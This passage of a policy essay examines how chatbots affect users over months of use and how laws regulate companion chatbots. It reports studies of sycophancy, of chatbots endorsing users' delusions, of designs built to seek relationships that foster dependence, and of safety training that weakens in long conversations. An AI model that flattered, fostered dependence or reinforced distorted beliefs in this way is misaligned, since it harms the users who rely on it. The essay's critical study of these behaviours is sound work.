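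In one of the experiments, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for a right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash has a stronger motive than 20 cents, but she doesn't get immediate feedback when the chatbot is wrong.

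The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, which used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People with access to the model answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without it. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy among those with access to only 16%.

Both experiments involved far more errors than a current chatbot makes on ordinary questions. It is reasonable to trust a source that is nearly always right, and nobody could verify everything. But people get little practice at noticing errors when they are rare, so users may do no better in real life than in the laboratory. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely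 to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. For the man in Ohio, checking the advice about his insulin would mean ringing a doctor, which he may have been trying to avoid by asking the chatbot.

### Preferring narrow tools and pausing the rest

Relins and Birks propose that public bodies use a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and they have the data and expertise to build it. A force that chooses a general-purpose model should document why. They would classify a product by the model inside it, so a recruitment or triage tool built on a general-purpose model would still count as general-purpose.

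They concede that narrow tools will often be unavailable. A more serious objection is that a known error rate can still be high. COMPAS was narrow, but courts would have been wrong to prefer it to a better general system just because its errors were easier to count. The rule about packaging also seems too strict. If a company fixes the task and the kind of user, it can measure much of what matters even when the underlying model is general, as Worledge and colleagues did with their court assistant. Preferring narrow tools is a sound default, provided an agency can choose the general system when it performs better in a comparison on the agency's own cases.

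The second proposal is to pause operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have methods and findings for the specific tasks involved. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient. Relins and Birks anticipate the objection that all AI is uncertain and that procedures exist to manage uncertainty. They respond that facial matching has a measured error rate and a literature on how it fails, whereas nobody yet knows what to measure in a chatbot's risk assessment. They also argue that a police force that has bought a system, trained its staff and promised savings will find it hard to stop using it.

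That last point is persuasive, but the proposal conflicts with their earlier claim that no evidence base exists before deployment and that each deployment has to generate its own "under operational conditions". If so, a strict pause would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to end it. The best solution is probably to run the model on live cases while hiding its output from the officers who decide them, as the FDA suggests for medical devices. This would show how the model performs, but not how officers respond to its output.

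A pause also leaves existing mistakes in place. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. Comparing the new system with an ideal human reviewer would be unfair when the actual reviewer has a few minutes per case. For decisions about a person's liberty or a child's safety, a pause still seems right where nobody has compared the system with human reviewers. A pause is harder to defend for tasks like checking a file against a list, where controlled evidence exists.

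Neither proposal does anything for people at home. Both depend on an organisation that chooses its tools and can be told to stop.

### Telling real oversight from nominal

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who is supposed to check the output, but three measurements give a better idea of whether anyone does.

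The simplest way to check human review is to measure the time spent per item. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each case, or less than five seconds a page. Trained research assistants applying the researchers' guidelines took 14.1 minutes. Too little time is good evidence that review is nominal, but ample time doesn't show that the review is real, because the reviewer may be reading something else.

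The override rate is useful only alongside an independent estimate of the system's error rate. If an audit finds errors in 5% of outputs and reviewers overrule 0.5%, reviewers are letting through at least nine in ten errors. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, because reviewers can reject sound advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Counting edits has a similar weakness, because some edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names and doses, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text between headings.

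Planting errors is the most direct way to test reviewers. Suppose a police force inserts 40 known errors into a month of AI-written summaries, and the reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%. In the same month they find 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 50, and the reviewers missed about 20. That assumption is the estimate's main weakness, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers. The planted errors should include omissions, since reviewers are likely to miss those most often, and someone must remove every planted error before an officer acts on it.

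A deployer can run this test on its staff, but a chatbot company can't secretly give the man in Ohio a wrong insulin dose to see whether he notices. It could test volunteers who agree to receive some false answers, though they would be more alert than he is at three in the morning. Recording how often users open the sources behind a medical answer would at least show how many never do.

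## Assessing what months of use do to a person

Most checks on chatbots assume episodic use. A grader reads a reply, perhaps with the few messages before it, and decides whether it breaks a rule. But in sustained use, a reply that breaks no rule can still move someone a little further in a direction she has been drifting for weeks, and the grader has no way to record that.

### How earlier conversations shape later ones

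Many chatbots store notes about their users, so something a woman types in March can affect an answer in June. If a note describes her sister as controlling, the chatbot may base later advice about the family on that description, whether or not it is true. Personalisation means using such notes and past conversations to adjust what the chatbot talks about and how.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of individual replies, and people like to hear that they are right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A slight bias towards agreement may hardly matter in one answer, but a person who brings every quarrel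 to the same chatbot is exposed to that bias each time.

People can also become attached to a chatbot, and what they ask of it changes. In the donated histories that Karnam and colleagues analysed, health came up 33% more often with GPT-4o than with an early GPT-3.5 model, and mental health 19% more often. Participants increasingly treated ChatGPT as a companion and disclosed a wider range of personal data. The new model may not be the only cause of these changes. Someone who started by asking for recipes may be asking about her marriage two years later, and she may trust the answer partly because the recipes were good.

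### Twenty acceptable replies

Suppose a woman's closest friend cancels dinner twice in a month. Over the next six weeks, the woman sends a chatbot twenty messages about it.

| Messages | What she wants | What the chatbot does | Why a grader would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | To know whether it is silly to feel hurt | Tells her that hurt is a natural reaction | It is kind and true |
| 5–9 | Help interpreting the friend's short texts | Lists possible reasons, including that the friend is pulling away | It is balanced |
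| 10–14 | To know whether several slights form a pattern | Agrees that they do, as she describes them | It fits her description |
| 15–17 | A polite way to decline the friend's next invitation | Drafts one | It is ordinary help with writing |
| 18–20 | Something to do on Saturday evening | Suggests a film and offers to discuss it afterwards | It is harmless |

In fact, the friend has a sick parent and hasn't told anyone. The chatbot has only the woman's account, so its replies contain no new evidence about the friend, but she may well treat them as a second opinion. Suppose she starts out 20% sure that her friend is avoiding her (odds of 1 to 4), and each reply raises those odds by 15%. No single reply raises her confidence by more than four percentage points. After twenty replies, the odds are about 16 times higher (1.15²⁰), and she is 80% sure. She has also turned down an invitation that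 could have given her the chance to learn she was wrong.

By the tenth message, a sensible confidant would probably have told her to ring her friend. Leaving that advice out of all twenty replies is a serious fault, but the grader can't mark down any particular reply for it, because no single reply needed to include it.

The numbers are invented, but studies of delusions describe the same process. *AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that "individually benign responses accumulate into patterns of reinforcement over time". *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how beliefs escalated in real conversations, reports that some of these beliefs began as role-play or fiction that the user later came to believe.

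### What trials can show about cause

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

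People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. Voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison isn't purely experimental either, because people assigned to voice talked for longer, and adjusting for time can undo the balance that random assignment created.

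In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested versions of a chatbot that were more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that covers humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user. The team, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, created the versions by adjusting a model's internal activity. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

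At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, attachment grew. Participants felt sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less.

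They found that pattern in 23% of participants. Some of those cases are probably random drift in people's ratings, so the comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a distant one. When the conversations were also about emotional matters rather than politics, it was one extra person for every 11.

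Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Letting the model use earlier chats also made little difference to most outcomes. This is evidence against treating memory as the main danger, at least over a month.

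*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent as much time with other people. The researchers chose topics where agreement would be risky, such as ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

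Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their general wellbeing did not change. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

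This trial is the most direct evidence that everyday use displaces human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. By the end of the intervention, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the most dependent users.

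### What ordinary use adds

Studies of ordinary use can cover longer periods and more people, but they can't easily separate a chatbot's effects from the reasons people turn to it. The academic study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with people appeared to explain the link. But nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, and someone whose life is going badly may both see fewer people and rely more on the app.

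Emotional use is also very uneven. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT used software to scan more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. With today's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people, but a trial with 2,000 participants would include about three of them. A trial can therefore find no average effect even if chatbots seriously harm this group.

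In a study led by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues used software to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might be losing touch with reality or with their own values. The most common severe problem, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, and some people who sent messages drafted by AI later regretted it.

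The rate of moderate or severe problems in conversations that users had given feedback on rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts. If the woman with the cancelled dinners had started a new conversation each evening, her twenty messages would have looked like several unremarkable chats. The companies with the best data also have an interest in a reassuring result, as they do with tests before release.

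### Who benefits

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products. Some of these people may have nobody else to talk to when they need it. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which companion apps supported isolated users and eased suicidal thoughts among students.

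Therapy software has been through more conventional trials. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the structured therapy chatbots Woebot and Tess reduced symptoms in the short term, but reviews found little advantage over active controls, where the comparison group also gets something to do, such as reading self-help material. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either four weeks with Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell further in the Therabot group, though a waiting list is easier to beat than an active control. The older procedures suit these therapy chatbots, like other specialist products, much better than they suit ChatGPT.

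Other trials have found neither benefit nor harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a night, even if the habit leads to fewer calls to friends over a year. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. For some participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial, it had replaced a colleague or a relative, but an isolated student may have had no one else to talk to.

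### Safeguards in long conversations

Long use can also weaken the protections a company has built in. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

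That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that the company expected 95% reliability in longer conversations. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. That month's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, though the announcement gives no starting rate.

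Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied an August update, reports tests in which graders score every reply a model gives in long conversations with simulated users. In conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. But the graders still score each reply separately, so the twenty replies about the cancelled dinners would probably score 100%.

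*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers replayed each conversation up to a certain message and had each model write the next reply. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Part of that improvement arises because the researchers deliberately selected harmful passages. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies.

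Adding 350 earlier messages still raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Pushback from the user can also increase failures. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), researchers from Stanford and the testing company Vals AI simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for most of the chatbots.

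Reviewing single replies is still worthwhile. Many replies in Moore and colleagues' transcripts endorsed a delusion outright, and a competent grader would have rejected them. The method fails in cases like the cancelled dinners, where no single reply is bad enough to reject.

### Judging the relationship and its direction

Xu and colleagues want to replace rules about wording with an assessment of the relationship, because the same comforting sentence can console one person and strengthen another's delusion. The assessment would cover the user's condition, the topic, the pattern forming across the exchanges, and product features such as memory and constant availability. The woman with the cancelled dinners belongs to no recognised vulnerable group, but this approach could still detect that she was withdrawing from her friend. The assessment would lapse when her situation changed. Children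 would keep extra protection based on their age, because a chatbot may shape what they expect of friendship without any sign in the conversation.

Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, draw on a workshop that included regulators' staff. They point out that risk frameworks usually assess a system before release or at fixed intervals, whereas these risks build up through use, and they want regulation to focus on changes in people's behaviour and wellbeing. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, are mainly concerned with the moral standing of AI, but they also propose "relational impact assessments". They compared seven governance frameworks and concluded that all treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool.

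An assessor could recruit a few thousand volunteers and measure their loneliness and time with friends every three months. If the volunteers also shared their conversations, she could track how often the chatbot questioned a claim or encouraged contact with other people. To learn what caused any changes, she would need the company to vary a feature at random, such as how readily the chatbot agrees.

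An assessor would then have to decide what counts as a good result, and researchers have no agreed measure. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion app users called "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a study that linked attachment to higher wellbeing but also to a less clear sense of self. Time spent is also a doubtful measure. Heavier users were lonelier in Fang and colleagues' trial, but in Zhao and colleagues' trial the heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than other users did, and the people who had had their accounts longest gained the most. An assessor who relied on one measure could approve a product that would fail on another.

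The assessment also intrudes on users' privacy, because someone has to keep and analyse months of their most intimate conversations. Moore and colleagues did not release their longer extracts because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks, but a summary may still record, perhaps wrongly, that a user was once suicidal. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests having software reduce each message to yes-or-no labels, so that analysts see less of the text. Researchers can avoid covert monitoring by asking users to donate their chat histories, but they can then study only volunteers.

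Paternalism is harder to avoid. An adult may know that a chatbot flatters her and enjoy it anyway, and a widower who talks to one every evening may not want a regulator's advice on whether to join a club. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues warn that labelling people as vulnerable can stigmatise them and become an excuse for overriding their view of what they need. Their proposal carries some of the same risk, because a chatbot that adjusts its replies to a "situation" it has inferred also acts on a judgement the user never agreed to.

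A less intrusive option is to show users the pattern and let them decide what to do. By the tenth message, the chatbot could have pointed out that the woman had raised the cancelled dinners on several evenings and that it had only her side of the story. She could then have ignored the remark or called her friend.

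## Writing rules for chatbots that form relationships

US states have started to regulate relationships with chatbots before researchers have agreed on how to measure these relationships. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, the legal category for chatbots that sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that three of these laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

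Supporters of separate laws for chatbots that form relationships argue that existing laws regulate other things. In *AI Systems that Perform Intimacy Need New Governance Frameworks*, Hayes (2026) argues that Canada's rules on online harm focus on content and its privacy laws on individual transactions, so neither addresses a product that simulates a relationship. A lawmaker who agrees still has to decide which chatbots to cover and what to require of the companies that provide them.

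### Which chatbots count as companions

The narrowest option is to cover only products sold as companions. *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated friendship, although California's statute doesn't mention marketing. A definition based on marketing would have the same weakness as one based on intended purpose, because a company could leave the category by rewriting its advertisements.

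New York's first law, in force since November 2025, defines AI companions mainly by their design. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. Lawyers already describe the New York definition in different ways. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* refers to systems marketed as companions, while Manatt, in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, thinks the definition also covers chatbots that weren't designed for that role.

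California defines companion chatbots by their capabilities. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes being able to sustain a relationship. Washington's definition omits social needs and requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) also drops the relationship requirement and covers any public system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Tobey and colleagues group Connecticut with Colorado, but Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) reports a definition much like Washington's.

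New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has the broadest definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", though it calls these systems "covered AI companions".

One can test the definitions on the woman whose friend cancelled dinner, supposing her chatbot was a general-purpose assistant with memory that she also used for recipes and work.

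| Law | What makes a chatbot a companion | Does it cover her chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025), Oregon | A design that simulates a relationship in three specified ways | Doubtful, since the company can say it designed an assistant |
| California | The ability to meet social needs | Probably |
| Washington | Human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship | Probably |
| Colorado | Simulating conversation as its primary function | Probably, though the company could dispute "primarily" |
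| New York (2026) | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Yes |

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't require a product to be designed for companionship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* considers the point uncertain. The narrow exemptions make coverage more likely. California exempts a bot used "only" for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, and few general assistants are used only for those. The 2026 New York law exempts customer service and research tools only if they cannot discuss anything else. A tool that can discuss other subjects loses the exemption, and that test comes close to a legal definition of a general-purpose chatbot.

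Broad definitions also cover products that nobody was worried about. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a friendly virtual hotel concierge that remembers returning guests. Whether that matters depends on the duties the rules impose. A hotel can easily add a notice that its concierge is software, but it would be absurd to make it audit the concierge for emotional dependence. Capability is still the better basis for a definition, because people can form a relationship with a product whose designers never planned one.

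### From reminders to design limits in California

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, imposes fairly light duties. The company must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis line, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. As passed, the law also required the company to tell users it *knows* are minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. A company that never asked a user's age could avoid these three additional duties.

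Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and it replaces those three duties from 2027. The statute's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires a company to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the other duties start in July 2027. By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the law appears to let a company turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening, which OpenAI had acknowledged can happen in long conversations.

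The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour. Several are familiar, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. For children, California closes a gap in FDA regulation by barring a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat them unless it is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

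Before releasing a new chatbot, a company must assess the risk of several harms to children, including severe psychological harm, and reduce the risks it finds. Companies must also undergo independent audits from 2029, or from 2032 if their annual revenue is below $500 million. Earlier versions of the bill also included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors (CalMatters, 2026), but the Legislature removed it. Without that duty, harm that builds up through individually acceptable replies is more likely to fall outside the law, unless the company's own assessment identifies it.

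### New York's twelve restricted features

S9051-B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on prohibitions. When the user is a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present output as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
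- raise the user's emotions uninvited
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- mislead minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults and professionals
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
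- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material
- use any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general prohibits by regulation

Most of these rules apply to outputs, which a grader can check one at a time. The limit on memory addresses sustained use directly. If the woman with the cancelled dinners had been sixteen, her chatbot would have had to start afresh each evening, so it could not have built on its earlier guesses about her friend. But it also could not have pointed out that she kept returning to the same complaint.

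The memory limit creates a more serious problem. Using one of OpenAI's safety summaries to protect a suicidal minor in New York would appear to break the law, because it makes no exception for safety. California's restriction expressly allows a chatbot to use information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the law and would do well to address this problem first.

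| | SB 243, as passed | SB 1119 | S9051-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties only for known minors | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | Check age before offering restricted features to anyone |
| Memory | No limit | Off by default, with a safety exception | No personal information from earlier sessions |
| Time | Reminder every three hours for minors | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | No limit |
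| Flattery | No rule | No excessive flattery "disproportionate to the context" | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty or minimum damages | At least $1,000 in damages per violation | Penalty of up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation |

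### What a notice can change

All twelve state laws require some form of disclosure. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts California's reasonable-person test with Washington's rule, which requires disclosure in every case. New York's 2025 law requires a notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and another every three hours if the interaction continues, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut, Washington and Georgia shorten the interval to one hour for minors.

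These intervals work better for long sessions than for relationships that develop over many short ones. The woman sent twenty messages over six weeks and probably never talked for three hours at a stretch. In California she might see no notice at all, because a reasonable person would know that ChatGPT isn't human.

The larger assumption is that people who know they are talking to software will treat it as a tool. Disclosure matters when people would otherwise be deceived. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. But someone who opens a chatbot app to talk about her day already knows it is software, so she learns nothing new from the disclosure.

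Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't prevent an emotional response to it. In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner reported an experiment in which 98 people each talked to a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot. Talking about their feelings did them as much good whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial knew they were talking to an AI, and many still became attached. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who knows that his companion is an AI but does not doubt that their relationship is real.

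Labeling messages as AI can still reduce the comfort people get from them. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that repeatedly reminding isolated users that their only source of support isn't human could hurt them. That harm is plausible but unproven, because the experiments tested a single exchange, while the laws require reminders throughout months of use. A trial could randomly vary how often users see a notice and measure their attachment and distress. For now, the evidence supports a clear notice at the start, but gives little reason to expect that repeating it hourly would weaken an attachment.

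### The EU and China

The EU AI Act also relies on disclosure. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This is usually obvious with a well-known chatbot, so the requirement adds little.

Article 5 goes further by banning AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Act's preamble says that the harm may accumulate over time, which makes the ban well suited to harm from sustained use. But an authority would have to show that the technique was manipulative, that it materially distorted the person's behaviour, and that significant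 harm was at least likely. A companion that begs a lonely user not to log off might meet that standard, but a chatbot that agrees too often probably would not. Loneliness is also not a listed vulnerability unless it arises from age, disability or the person's social or economic situation.

Bennett School argues that the Act fails to cover companion chatbots because its rules on emotion recognition apply only to biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not to feelings inferred from text. That criticism is correct. Bennett School also claims that the banned practices focus on workplaces and schools, but this is true only of the ban on emotion recognition. The bans on manipulation and exploitation also apply at home, although violations are hard to prove.

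In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. Providers also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a person had to take over if a user explicitly spoke of suicide. Such assessments could detect the slow withdrawal that American notices miss, but they would intrude on privacy as much as any other long-term monitoring.

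### Age checks, flattery and free speech

The strictest state laws protect children by asking adults to prove their age. In New York, a company may not offer any of the twelve features to an adult whose age it hasn't checked, so an adult who refuses would get a chatbot that can't retain information about her health problems from one day to the next. In California, she could be limited to two hours a day. The checks need not be very intrusive. Eichen and Leong explain that California expects phones and app stores to pass on an age bracket, such as 16 to 17. Browser users may instead need a face scan or an identity check. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or preserves anonymity, and to delete the data afterwards. These checks burden adults, but the alternative in SB 243 rewarded companies for not knowing how old their users were.

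New York's ban on flattery is harder to defend as written. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a seventeen-year-old asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "I think the second is excellent" might be honest feedback, a personal opinion and flattery all at once. California's wording at least allows praise that the work deserves. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier text of that state's law, targets excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", so proving a violation would require evidence of the company's aims.

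A regulator could make the rule more precise by testing for sycophancy. A tester could submit the same essay many times, sometimes as the pupil's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the marks. A consistent difference would be good evidence of sycophancy, and the regulator could set a limit on how large that difference may be. Basing a penalty on a pattern across many replies would be fairer than basing it on one compliment.

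Restricting what a chatbot may express also raises First Amendment questions. The US Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, but in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A rule against chatbots expressing personal opinions looks more like the video game ban. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of a case, declined to decide that it was. Limits on memory, notifications and session length seem safer, since they regulate how a product works rather than the ideas it expresses. Colorado's law states that it does not authorise content moderation that would violate the US Constitution, but leaves the courts to decide which moderation would do so.

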